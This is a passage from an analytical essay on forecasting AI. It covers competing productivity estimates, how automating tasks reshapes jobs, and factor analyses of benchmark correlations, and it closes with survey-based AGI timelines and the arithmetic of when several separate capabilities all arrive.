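| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |

The exposure figure makes the largest difference, and would alone raise Acemoglu's estimate from 0.07 to 0.21 points a year. Acemoglu used a study of which tasks in each job language models could speed up. Aghion and Bunel preferred a study based on the abilities each job requires, which found that AI could affect around 60% of work in the United States. The two forecasts therefore disagree mainly because one counts abilities, although both are presented as counting tasks. Aghion and Bunel also assumed that the share of work affected is about equal to the share of GDP affected.

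They have a better case on the second input, the share of exposed tasks worth automating. Using 23% for a whole decade implies that AI will not get cheaper, and the vision study included scenarios with falling costs. Aghion and Bunel used an estimate that computing costs fall by 22% a year, and found that about half of the exposed tasks would be worth automating within ten years. The graphics-chip prices that Baily and colleagues collected support that estimate, falling by about 21% a year between 2007 and 2024. If costs halved every year, the share would be around 80%.

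For the third input, Aghion and Bunel added an experiment in which programmers gained 55.8% from using an AI assistant. Acemoglu had left it out because the programming task was so narrow. Aghion and Bunel also used a gain of 25% for customer service staff, the level reached after a few months, while Acemoglu used the first month's 14%. All these experiments predate the reasoning models of late 2024, so both averages may be out of date.

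Aghion and Bunel's plausible range runs from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, so Acemoglu's result is at the bottom of it. They also compared AI with earlier technologies. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 points in Europe when factories electrified in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom. If AI has a similar effect, it will add between 0.8 and 1.3 points a year. This method treats AI as one general-purpose technology, and it gives a higher forecast than the task count in the same paper. A higher forecast is expected, because comparing AI with electricity and computers assumes that AI will be one of the great successes.

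Economic data cannot yet settle the matter, because a small effect in the first few years fits both forecasts. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that older causes probably explain the recent pickup.

Both leave out AI's effect on research. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge this and suggest it may make their estimate too low, though they also warn that a few dominant technology companies could hold growth back. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy after excluding the most important channels. The criticism is fair if readers take 0.07 as a forecast for AI as a whole. The figure is defensible, but probably low, as an estimate of what happens when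 firms use AI to do today's work a bit more cheaply.

### How automating one task changes the rest of a job

Tasks within a job depend on one another, but Hulten's theorem adds them up as if they were independent. *AI Economics* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who drafts twice as fast but still has to wait for client meetings, reviews and court dates.

Jones's favourite example is the radiologist. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training them. There are now more radiologists than before, and they earn more. To see how this can happen, suppose a radiologist spends three-quarters of her time reading scans and the rest advising surgeons and talking to patients. If AI reads all the scans, she can handle four times as many cases. Each hour of her advice is now worth more, because it turns four times as many scans into treatment. Whether hospitals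 want more or fewer radiologists depends on how many more scans doctors order. If doctors order five times as many, hospitals will need more radiologists, but if they order only twice as many, hospitals will need half as many radiologists.

An Uber driver, by contrast, would have almost no tasks left if cars could drive themselves, and Jones expects drivers' wages to fall. Automating 75% of a job can thus raise pay while automating all of it lowers pay, so a forecaster can't predict the effect on wages just by counting the tasks that AI can do.

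Automation can also raise the value of doing the remaining tasks well. Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, shows why. In the model, a product works only if every step succeeds. If there are ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, about 60% of products work. If a machine takes over five of the steps and never fails, 77% work. Raising a worker's success rate at one of the other steps by one percentage point adds 0.63 working products per hundred without the machine and 0.81 with it, so automation gives the employer more reason to pay for a careful worker.

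### What a task list leaves out

A task list describes the jobs that exist when it is written. Many exposure studies use O*NET, an American catalogue of occupations and their tasks. It can show that AI could help an insurance clerk check claims, but not that an insurer might redesign its policies so that nobody has to check most claims. This kind of redesign eventually made electric motors worthwhile.

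A forecast that counts tasks must also deal with new ones, such as repairing computers or typing figures into spreadsheets, which nobody did in 1900. For Acemoglu and Restrepo, new tasks keep people in work. Jones and Tonetti cannot simply add them to their model, because it treats every task as essential, so each added task could hold up production. They instead treat a new activity as a new way of doing a permanent task. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. This approach works well for tilling but less well for things that people did not previously want or could not imagine. A forecaster who leaves those out will probably underestimate both the gains from AI and the demand for workers.

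The hardest problem is defining "exposed". To mark a task as exposed, a researcher has to imagine an AI, usually one system with one level of ability, and decide whether it could help. Acemoglu's formula combines figures for several kinds of AI. The 19.9% is for language models, the 23% for cameras and image recognition, and the 27% for chatbots that help people write and answer customers. Multiplying them treats AI as a single technology that is as useful, and as costly, in an office as on a factory inspection line, which is a very crude description of AI to use in a careful count of tasks.

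Averaging over different kinds of AI can distort a forecast even when every input is correct. Suppose exposed tasks fall into two equal groups. In the first, AI is worth using for 80% of tasks and saves half the cost. In the second, it is worth using for 20% and saves a tenth. The average saving across all exposed tasks is 21%, but multiplying the average rate of use (50%) by the average of the two savings (30%) gives only 15%. Firms generally adopt AI first where it saves most, so forecasts that multiply averages will tend to be too low.

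Some economists have begun to split the calculation by industry. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* summarises work by Filippucci and colleagues, who apply Acemoglu's approach to each industry with slow, medium and fast adoption. They project that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and Britain, where finance and other knowledge-intensive services are large, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in countries such as Italy and Japan. A forecaster could also split AI, estimating exposure, cost and savings separately for language models, vision systems and robots. She would then need to predict when each will be good enough and cheap enough for the work, so she would again be estimating dates for a list of capabilities.

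## Do AI capabilities rise together?

Estimating a separate date for each capability is worthwhile only if capabilities advance separately. If models that get better at programming also get better at law and medicine, a forecaster can follow one trend and lose little accuracy. Several research groups have compared many models' scores on many tests and found that the scores are strongly correlated. They disagree about the cause, which matters more for forecasting than the strength of the correlation.

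### From a table of scores to a general factor

Here is an invented example, in which four models take three tests. The last two columns summarise the other three.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Images | Overall | Images against maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 40 | −1.6 | +0.9 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 20 | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 60 | +1.8 | +0.8 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 40 | +1.2 | −0.9 |

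*Correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores move together, from 1 (perfectly) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (in opposite directions). In this example, the correlation is 0.85 between maths and coding, 0.67 between coding and images, and 0.32 between maths and images.

*Principal component analysis* summarises such a table with as few numbers per model as possible. It rescales the tests so that each has the same average and spread, then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. Here the weights are 0.57 for maths, 0.65 for coding and 0.50 for images, which give the "Overall" column. This *first component* accounts for 75% of the variation. The method then finds another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the overall score, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. This second sum contrasts images (weight 0.80) with maths (−0.60) and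 accounts for a further 23%. The overall score shows that C is ahead of D, but not that D is better at maths.

*Factor analysis* is a similar method. It assumes that each score depends partly on abilities that other tests also measure and partly on things specific to that test, including luck, and it describes only the shared part. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable. With either method, when one dimension accounts for most of the differences between models across many tests, researchers call it a *general factor*. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed one for people's test scores in 1904. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), it usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation between people.

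These percentages sound more impressive than they are. If *k* tests all had the same correlation *r* with one another, the first component's share would be

share = (1 + (k − 1) r) / k

so twelve tests with a correlation of 0.79 would give about 81%. The share is mostly the average correlation in another form. Small tables also produce large first components by chance. To guard against this, researchers generate tables of random numbers of the same size and keep only components larger than the random ones. The four invented models would fail this check, despite their 75%.

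### How closely the scores agree

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, though its notes on method give the number of benchmarks as 15. A rank correlation compares only the order in which two tests place the models, so it doesn't matter if one test is much harder. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks on the same subject and 0.68 for benchmarks on different subjects. A model's rank in programming therefore predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as it predicts its rank on another programming test.

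Some of these correlations come from as few as five models. They also depend on which models are included. METR's time-horizon results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, and almost any test would rank those two correctly. Models released within a single year are harder to rank, so a test that covers only those will tend to correlate less with other tests.

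In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after Google released Gemini 3, Greg Burnham looked for smaller dimensions of AI capability besides the general one. In the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the first principal component accounted for about half of the variation. Its weights on the twelve most important benchmarks were all positive and ranged from 0.19 to 0.30, so no single subject dominated it.

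The next component was only borderline larger than chance would produce. It had positive weights on benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or carries out a long job, and negative weights on video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics problems. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, so Burnham called it "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. Many test scores were missing, and he filled the gaps with estimates from similar models. That is probably harmless for a large component, but it makes a small one like Claudiness less certain.

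Larger collections also show a strong general factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined over 4,000 openly available models' answers to individual questions on six benchmarks. They chose to describe the results with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark.

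Hardy and colleagues also estimated how model size and training affect each factor. Ten times as many parameters raised the general factor by about one unit on their scale, but moved five of the six benchmark-specific factors by 0.13 or less. The exception was the factor for a knowledge test. Training models to follow chat-style instructions raised the factor specific to instruction-following by 1.8 and slightly lowered the general factor. It also lowered the factor for "soft reasoning", which involves working out answers from stories, by about one unit, though that estimate was much less stable.

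Increasing a model's size therefore seems to improve most of its abilities at once, while some other kinds of training improve one ability and may weaken another. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor among open models is largely a proxy for their size.

### Release dates and reasoning models

New models beat old ones at nearly everything, so a table that covers several years will contain strong correlations between abilities even if each improves for its own reasons. Similarly, camera quality and processor speed would correlate strongly across ten years of mobile phones, although a better lens doesn't make the processor faster.

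To reduce this problem, Krakauer compared models only with others from the same period. He used four tests, covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

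Krakauer's explanation is that developers in 2023 followed the same recipe of bigger networks and more data, so their models differed mainly in scale. Developers then began to specialise, and from September 2024 reasoning models pulled ahead on difficult problems. The fall to 64% fits this explanation, and Krakauer calls the result suggestive, but the last period has only four models, too few to check against random data.

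The fall has better support in the middle two periods. With a graduate-level science test added to the other four, the first component's share fell from 92% to 77% between those periods, and the component passed the check against random data in both. Each period still had only seven models, though. By 2024 the best models were also close to full marks on the older tests. When nearly every model scores above 90%, much of the remaining difference is luck, and correlations can fall without models becoming more specialised.

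Krakauer also removed the first component from the five-test data. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which he interprets as abilities trading off against one another. The method itself produces most of that result. All five tests had nearly equal weights, so removing the first component is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average from its scores. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model above its average on one test has to be below it on others. With five tests, this forces an average correlation of about −0.25 whether or not any trade-off exists.

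Among the pairs that stayed positive, competition mathematics went with graduate science, and school mathematics went with programming. These pairings may reflect one ability for long reasoning and another for routine step-by-step work, in addition to the much larger common dimension.

### Do tests of paid work measure something else?

Some newer benchmarks imitate paid work. If they measured something distinct from academic ability, forecasters of AI's economic effects would need a separate curve for them. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether they do, using July 2026 data from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs every model through the same set of tests. Zhu wrote down the hypotheses and thresholds only 59 minutes before downloading the data, according to the computer's time stamps.

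Zhu used twelve benchmarks, including four economic ones that cover professional assignments, command-line tasks, customer service with software tools, and banking requests. Each model at a particular reasoning setting counted as one configuration, and 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

The average correlation was 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79% of the variation, about what the formula gives. Zhu extracted three factors in the factor analysis because a single factor would account for 100% of the shared variation by definition. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation, and release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on that factor.

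Zhu then removed the straight-line trend over time from each benchmark. If scores on a test rise by ten points a year, for example, a model that scores ten points higher than one released a year earlier gets the same adjusted score. When Zhu repeated the factor analysis on the adjusted scores, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%.

The estimated fall of 14.9 percentage points is very uncertain, with a 95% range from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33. Counting each model once, instead of once per setting, gave a share of 90.2% before the adjustment and a fall of 24 points. Some general factor remains after the adjustment in both versions, so models that are ahead of their time on one test tend to be ahead on the others too.

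Which figure to use depends on the forecaster's question. The 59.6% figure describes how alike the strengths of models from the same period are, which is useful to a company choosing between two current models. It is not simply a corrected version of 74.5%, because the time trend it removes includes real progress. Someone predicting 2030 cares about that trend and has to ask why all the scores have been rising.

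The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. In the adjusted data, only one factor was larger than expected by chance, but Zhu also did an exploratory analysis of the three-factor version. The loadings below measure how strongly each test depends on each factor. The column names paraphrase Zhu's descriptions.

| Benchmark | Work-like tasks | Academic knowledge | Hard physics and reasoning |
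|---|---|---|---|
| Professional assignments (economic) | 0.84 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| Command-line jobs (economic) | 1.01 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| Banking requests (economic) | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Customer service (economic) | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| Broad factual knowledge | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Following instructions | −0.13 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Research-level physics | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

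The four economic tests load most heavily on the same factor. But a factual knowledge test that penalizes wrong guesses loads on that factor more heavily than two of the economic tests do, so "economic" is a doubtful name for it. The factors also overlap heavily, and the third has a correlation of about 0.7 with each of the other two.

Finally, Zhu tested whether several factors predict an economic score better than one index. Zhu left out one benchmark at a time and summarised each model's other eleven scores as either a plain average or three factors. A formula fitted to four-fifths of the configurations then predicted the missing score for the rest. The plain average accounted for 77% of the variation in the economic scores, and the three factors for 81%.

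The improvement is small but unlikely to be luck, since the 95% range for the reduction in error excluded zero. Zhu found a similar or slightly larger improvement for the eight other benchmarks, so it is not specific to the economic ones. The improvement depended on using simple linear formulas. Three factors did worse than the plain average with more flexible methods based on decision trees, which predicted less accurately overall.

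The two results look contradictory because the check for a separate factor is much stricter. A second factor had to account for about as much variation as one and a half tests, and the largest candidate accounted for less than one test. A real but minor ability would fail that check but could still improve a prediction slightly. A forecaster who uses one index misses about a fifth of the differences in economic scores, and adding more factors recovers only a small part of that.

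### Tests for robots

Language models learn from much the same text, which alone might make their abilities rise together. A better test of the single-technology view would include abilities that depend on other kinds of data. For *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) collected scores for 51 models on twelve benchmarks of *physical AI*, which here means understanding space, objects and movement well enough to guide a robot.

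All the correlations were positive, but they averaged 0.49, well below the 0.79 that Zhu found. The first component accounted for 55% of the variation. Noise may explain some of the lower agreement, because most of the scores came from developers' own reports rather than one common set-up.

To find out what the common part was, Navasardyan and Davtyan estimated each model's general ability using only nine benchmarks with no special link to physical skills, such as reading documents and answering science questions. This estimate had a correlation of 0.95 with the first component of the physical benchmarks. When they removed general ability from the physical scores, the average correlation fell to 0.25, and the number of benchmark pairs with a correlation above 0.5 fell from 34 to 6. A model that is good at reading documents is therefore usually good at questions about space, but about half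 of what the physical tests have in common comes from something else.

Two of the pairs that stayed close were near duplicates. In one, both tests require a model to point at a place in a picture. Duplicates affect a capability index because an average counts an ability once for each test of it. When Navasardyan and Davtyan merged the two closest pairs, 22 of the 51 models moved by at least three places in the ranking.

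Specialised training also helped. A small robotics model from the Chinese company Tencent came sixth in a ranking based on four of the benchmarks, ahead of general models with many times as many parameters. None of the twelve benchmarks involves a working robot. Models answer questions about images or video, or mark a point in a picture, so the audit cannot show whether skill at handling objects rises along with skill at describing them.

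### The deep world and the contingent world

Burnham offers two explanations for the general factor. In a *deep* world, one ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can raise only that ability, and doing so improves the model at everything. In a *contingent* world, models have many abilities that each take separate work to improve, and developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

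Deep and contingent worlds produce nearly the same table of scores. A company's models might score 20, then 40, then 60 in each of mathematics, programming and law over three years. In a deep world, all three gains came from better training of one general ability. In a contingent world, they came from separate, equally funded teams for each subject. An analyst who sees only the scores would find perfect correlations between the subjects in both worlds, and a first principal component that explains 100% of the variance.

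Controlling for release date does not solve the problem. Among models released in the same month, a rich company's model may lead in every subject because the company could afford a team for each one.

Psychologists have had a similar argument since Godfrey Thomson replied to Spearman in 1916. Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without any general ability if each test draws on many small abilities and the tests share some of them. Krakauer therefore separates the statistical pattern, which almost everyone accepts, from the claim that a single capacity causes it.

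AI's history has examples of both worlds. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Later, language models that learned to predict the next word of web text overtook specialised systems at one language task after another. Hardy and colleagues' finding about size also favours a deep world, since a larger network does better at most tasks without anyone working on each one. But a larger network usually trains on more text too, and that text covers law, medicine and programming together, so its abilities in these fields may have improved together because developers added training text for all of them at once.

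Claudiness is evidence for a contingent world because Anthropic concentrated on programming and long tasks that use software, and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham considers this evidence weak and thinks developers' spending is a better clue. Developers have invested heavily in specialised data, such as simulated workplaces for particular industries, which they would hardly need if general training improved everything. However, they might buy this data even if training on it carried over well to other tasks.

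The two worlds lead to different forecasts. In a deep world, a company could train its models only to do AI research and expect them to improve at accounting as well. Tom Davidson's model of takeoff, in which effective compute alone determines which tasks AI can do, fits this world well. In a contingent world, Davidson's model would work only while developers kept spreading their effort across all kinds of tasks.

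Burnham sees no obstacle in principle to training models on every kind of task. But if little carries over from one task to another, developers must pay for each improvement separately, and abilities will keep rising together only as long as revenue and investment keep growing. If money became scarce, developers would have to choose which abilities to improve, and abilities that had risen together for years could quickly diverge. Forecasters could not predict this from past correlations.

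### What a general factor misses about people

The correlations describe differences between models and are very little help in judging how far models are from people. The ADeLe Team, who developed a method for rating test questions by the abilities they require, explain that factor analysis cannot detect an ability that nearly all models have or nearly all lack, because it causes no differences between them. Suppose the four invented models also took a test of remembering last month's conversations and all scored zero. The overall column would not change, so a forecaster who relied on it would not learn that the models lacked this ability.

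Models can differ from one another mainly along one dimension and still have strengths and weaknesses very unlike a person's. Pocket calculators, similarly, may differ from one another mainly in speed, but a faster one is no closer to writing a letter. The ADeLe Team think it inconsistent to say that models have only one to three abilities and also that their abilities are jagged, but the first claim compares models with one another and the second compares them with people.

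Haznitrama and colleagues found both patterns in the same ten models. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people, and also gave versions to human volunteers, with at most eleven people per test. The models' average scores on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average scores on general benchmarks, so the general factor carried over to unfamiliar material.

The models nevertheless had different weaknesses from people. One test consists of grids of patterns with a missing piece. People get about 81% right when the patterns are pictures, according to earlier research, and the volunteers got about 44% when letters and symbols replaced the pictures. Models generally did better with text than with images. In another test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid boxes that cannot contain one. People make mistakes because they forget which boxes they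 have opened. The models had access to the full record and still made mistakes, especially with images. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text to the pictures that contained no new information.

Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse on the versions of the tests that people found harder. For the other eight models, the pattern of difficulty was unrelated to the human one or reversed.

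Factor studies also disagree about how many abilities there are. Zhu lists earlier work that found three factors among 29 models and eight among 60, using different tests and different rules for deciding how many factors to keep. The ADeLe Team attributes much of this disagreement to the changing population of models and to test collections that leave out large areas of ability. Psychologists, by contrast, had decades to assemble varied tests for people, whose abilities hardly changed in that time.

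The team instead defines 18 abilities in advance, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences. They rate how much of each ability a question requires and build a profile of how a model's success falls as the requirements rise. They then use the profile to predict the model's answers to questions from unfamiliar tasks. Given one question that the model answers correctly and one that it gets wrong, the profile assigns the first a higher chance of success 73 to 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Since the ratings do not depend on differences between models, the method could record an ability that every model lacks. But it cannot show whether the 18 abilities advance separately, because the team chose the list.

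### Unusual tests and narrow training

Burnham suggests a way to distinguish the two worlds, though he has not tried it. Researchers would test models on an unusual ability that no developer had trained for and see whether the general factor predicts the scores. It should predict them well in a deep world, while in a contingent world the ability should lag behind others or vary without much pattern.

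Such a test is hard to find because outsiders don't know what developers put in their training data. Burnham also suspects that a new benchmark gets more attention when the best models do badly on it, so the well-known unusual tests may be a biased sample. Researchers could avoid some of these problems by choosing the subject before trying any model, writing the questions after the models had finished training, and keeping them secret.

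Haznitrama and colleagues' tests come fairly close to what Burnham wants, and the results are mixed. The overall correlation with general benchmarks was 0.86, which suggests a deep world, but the correlation for the picture version of the pattern puzzles was only 0.09. Both figures come from at most ten models, so either could change a good deal. The puzzles are also decades old, so models have probably seen descriptions of them.

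A training experiment would be more direct. A developer could take two copies of the same model and give one extra training on programming alone and the other, as a comparison, the same amount on a broad mixture. Researchers would test both on subjects far from programming, such as contract law or interpreting photographs. If the programming copy gained ten points in programming and eight in law, the world would be close to deep, but if it gained only one in law, the world would be close to contingent.

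The answer could well fall in between and differ from pair to pair, since programming may help with mathematics far more than with photographs. A table of such ratios would help forecasters most, because they could group the abilities that advance together and forecast separate dates only for the rest.

A rougher version of this test is possible with existing models. Hardy and colleagues' result on instruction training looks like weak transfer, but the developers of those models differed in many other ways, and nobody assigned the training at random. Navasardyan and Davtyan's collection includes about a dozen models that developers adapted from a named general model for robotics or spatial tasks. Researchers could compare each of these with its parent on tests of reading and science. Higher scores after robotics training would be evidence of transfer, but a drop could just mean that the extra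 training had overwritten older skills.

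## How the choice of unit changes forecast dates

In October 2023, some AI researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated the same for every *occupation*, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. The dates are almost seventy years apart, although the two questions seem to describe the same event. Jobs are made of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

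### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe their survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in the previous year at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and 2,778 took part. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, explains in its *FAQ* that participants were assigned questions at random. The question about tasks went to 1,714 people and the question about occupations to 774. Any large difference between the two groups' answers must therefore come from the questions, not the people.

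Both questions told respondents to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to think about what machines could do, whether or not anyone would adopt them. Each respondent gave three points on a curve of probability over time. Half estimated the number of years for fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), and the other half estimated probabilities for fixed numbers of years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves and read off the year in which the average reached 50%.

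This detail of format also affected the answers. On the question about tasks, people who supplied years put the 50% point 17 years away, and people who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away. That is a big effect for a change that should make no difference, but it is only a quarter of the gap between tasks and occupations, which has appeared in every published round:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
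|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Grace and colleagues also calculated a date from respondents' estimates of progress in their own fields. Each person estimated what share of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered since they joined it. If a vision researcher thinks her field has covered a quarter of the distance in five years, the rest would take another fifteen at the same pace. The median result was 19 years, or about 2042. Answers from the same body of researchers thus led to dates of 2042 by field, 2047 by task and 2116 by occupation.

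Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know what causes it. One possible cause is that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. But the curve for tasks reaches only about 80% by 2116, so this could explain the whole gap only if the people who answered about occupations gave roughly a 40% chance to a disruption that delays full automation past that year, and few people are that pessimistic. An earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), suggests that respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought of jobs but not when they thought of tasks, or that they may have estimated when employers would actually replace workers, despite the instructions.

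The order of the questions is probably a better explanation. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, one group of respondents gave dates for four particular ones (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Someone who has just thought hard about automating surgery will find it difficult to answer casually about every job at once. All jobs are automated only when the hardest one is, and only this group had been prompted to look for that job. The category they named most often was computer and mathematical work, in which AI has since made some of its fastest progress.

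Respondents who dated "every task" do not seem to have imagined a list of tasks. Grace and colleagues (the 2024 version) report that respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, by 2050. That is three years after the date for every task. A machine could in principle be better than human mathematicians without solving a problem that has defeated them, but it seems more likely that people thought of "every task" as a general level of ability and of the prize problem as a single, very difficult achievement. In a future round, AI Impacts could test this explanation by asking half of the respondents about the four jobs before asking about tasks. If the date moved decades later, the order of the questions would be the main cause.

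### One number from two answers

Most readers have probably heard only the date for tasks. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked twenty articles that cited the 2024 version of the paper. Seven of them reported a date for full automation. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and one gave the dates for both tasks and occupations.

The gap is already present in the raw answers Adamczewski lists, before any curve-fitting. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that machines could do every task within twenty years but a 2% chance that they could do every occupation. He proposes pooling the two sets of answers with equal weight, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

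Pooling the two questions prevents anyone from picking the date they like best, but the pooled median is odd because it falls between questions that people answered very differently. Opinion on occupations was also polarised. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents who thought full automation almost impossible by then and another who thought it almost certain, so a date in the middle describes neither cluster. He recommends quoting two points on the curve instead of the median alone, which at least shows the uncertainty.

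### The expert panel of 2026

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results when it described the survey's method in October 2025. More recent dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. The panel consists of AI scientists, company staff, policy researchers, economists and *superforecasters* (people with an outstanding record of predicting events).

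The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's answers to questions about AGI from April and May 2026. For the panel, AGI means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

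People tend to quote the 2050 date without its condition. Allowing for the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century, the probability is 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching even odds in about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate answers. The experts were also estimating when there would be agreement that AGI had arrived, which could be some years after AGI itself.

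The panel has had trouble with questions of this form before. In its first round, experts estimated what share of panelists would say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a probability. The comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) show that readers objected and the institute corrected the wording. The readers were right, because an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would also answer 23%.

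The same experts gave much earlier dates for a single skill. METR's time horizon has a stricter version that requires a model to succeed at 80% of tasks of a given length. On that measure, the median expert expected a model to reach eight hours on software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. So the panel put twenty years between eight-hour software tasks and AGI, even though its definition of AGI leaves out physical work. The panel's AGI date is also later than the 2047 that researchers gave in 2023, although those researchers had to include physical work and had not seen the progress that followed. Some of this difference may come from asking different people, but the panel's definition also made its members consider every office occupation, much as the 2023 question about occupations did.

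The software date already looks late. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon was an hour and a half, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings from there. If the 80% horizon doubles every four to five months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for the 50% horizon, it would reach eight hours around the end of 2026.

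### The arithmetic of ten capabilities

Some of these gaps come from differences in forecasters or wording. But a single forecaster with one set of beliefs will also give different dates for different events, depending on how separate she thinks the capabilities are.

Suppose she expects each of ten capabilities in 2036, with a standard deviation of five years, so that each has about a two-thirds chance of arriving between 2031 and 2041. She can split the uncertainty about each date into a part that all ten share, such as the supply of chips, and a part that belongs to one capability, such as a shortage of data for training robots:

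date of capability i = 2036 + 5 × (√ρ × S + √(1 − ρ) × Oᵢ)

S is the shared luck and Oᵢ is the capability's own luck. Both are random numbers from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between any two dates is ρ. The two weights keep each date's standard deviation at five years whatever the correlation.

An event that needs all ten capabilities happens when the last one arrives. Shared luck moves all ten dates by the same amount and averages zero, so it does not affect the expected date of the last one. That leaves the largest of the ten values of Oᵢ. If someone draws ten independent numbers from this bell curve many times, the largest averages 1.54 and the smallest −1.54. Therefore

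expected date of the last capability = 2036 + 5 × 1.54 × √(1 − ρ)

expected date of the earliest capability = 2036 − 5 × 1.54 × √(1 − ρ)

| Correlation between dates | Any one expected | All ten expected | Chance of all ten by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2028 | 2044 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 2031 | 2041 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 2033 | 2039 | 23% |
| 1 (move as one) | 2036 | 2036 | 50% |

Someone who treats AI as one rising level would use the bottom row and forecast 2036 for both events. Someone who thinks the capabilities are independent would put the events sixteen years apart, even with the same forecast for each capability. If capabilities are separate, events that require all of them come later, while events that require only one come sooner. The bundle view therefore does not always imply a slow future. Someone who worries about AI that can design a pathogen, or about a single breakthrough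 in weapons research, should expect trouble sooner if capabilities are separate.

The effect depends much more on the forecaster's uncertainty than on how many capabilities she lists. Doubling the list from ten independent capabilities to twenty would move "all" only from 2044 to 2045, whereas keeping ten and doubling the standard deviation from five years to ten would move it to 2051. A standard deviation of five years is modest for this field. The expert panel's middle range for AGI, 2039 to 2065, corresponds to about 19 years. With that much uncertainty about each capability, the last of ten would arrive on average 29 years after the typical one if they were independent, and 13 years after it even at a correlation of 0.8.

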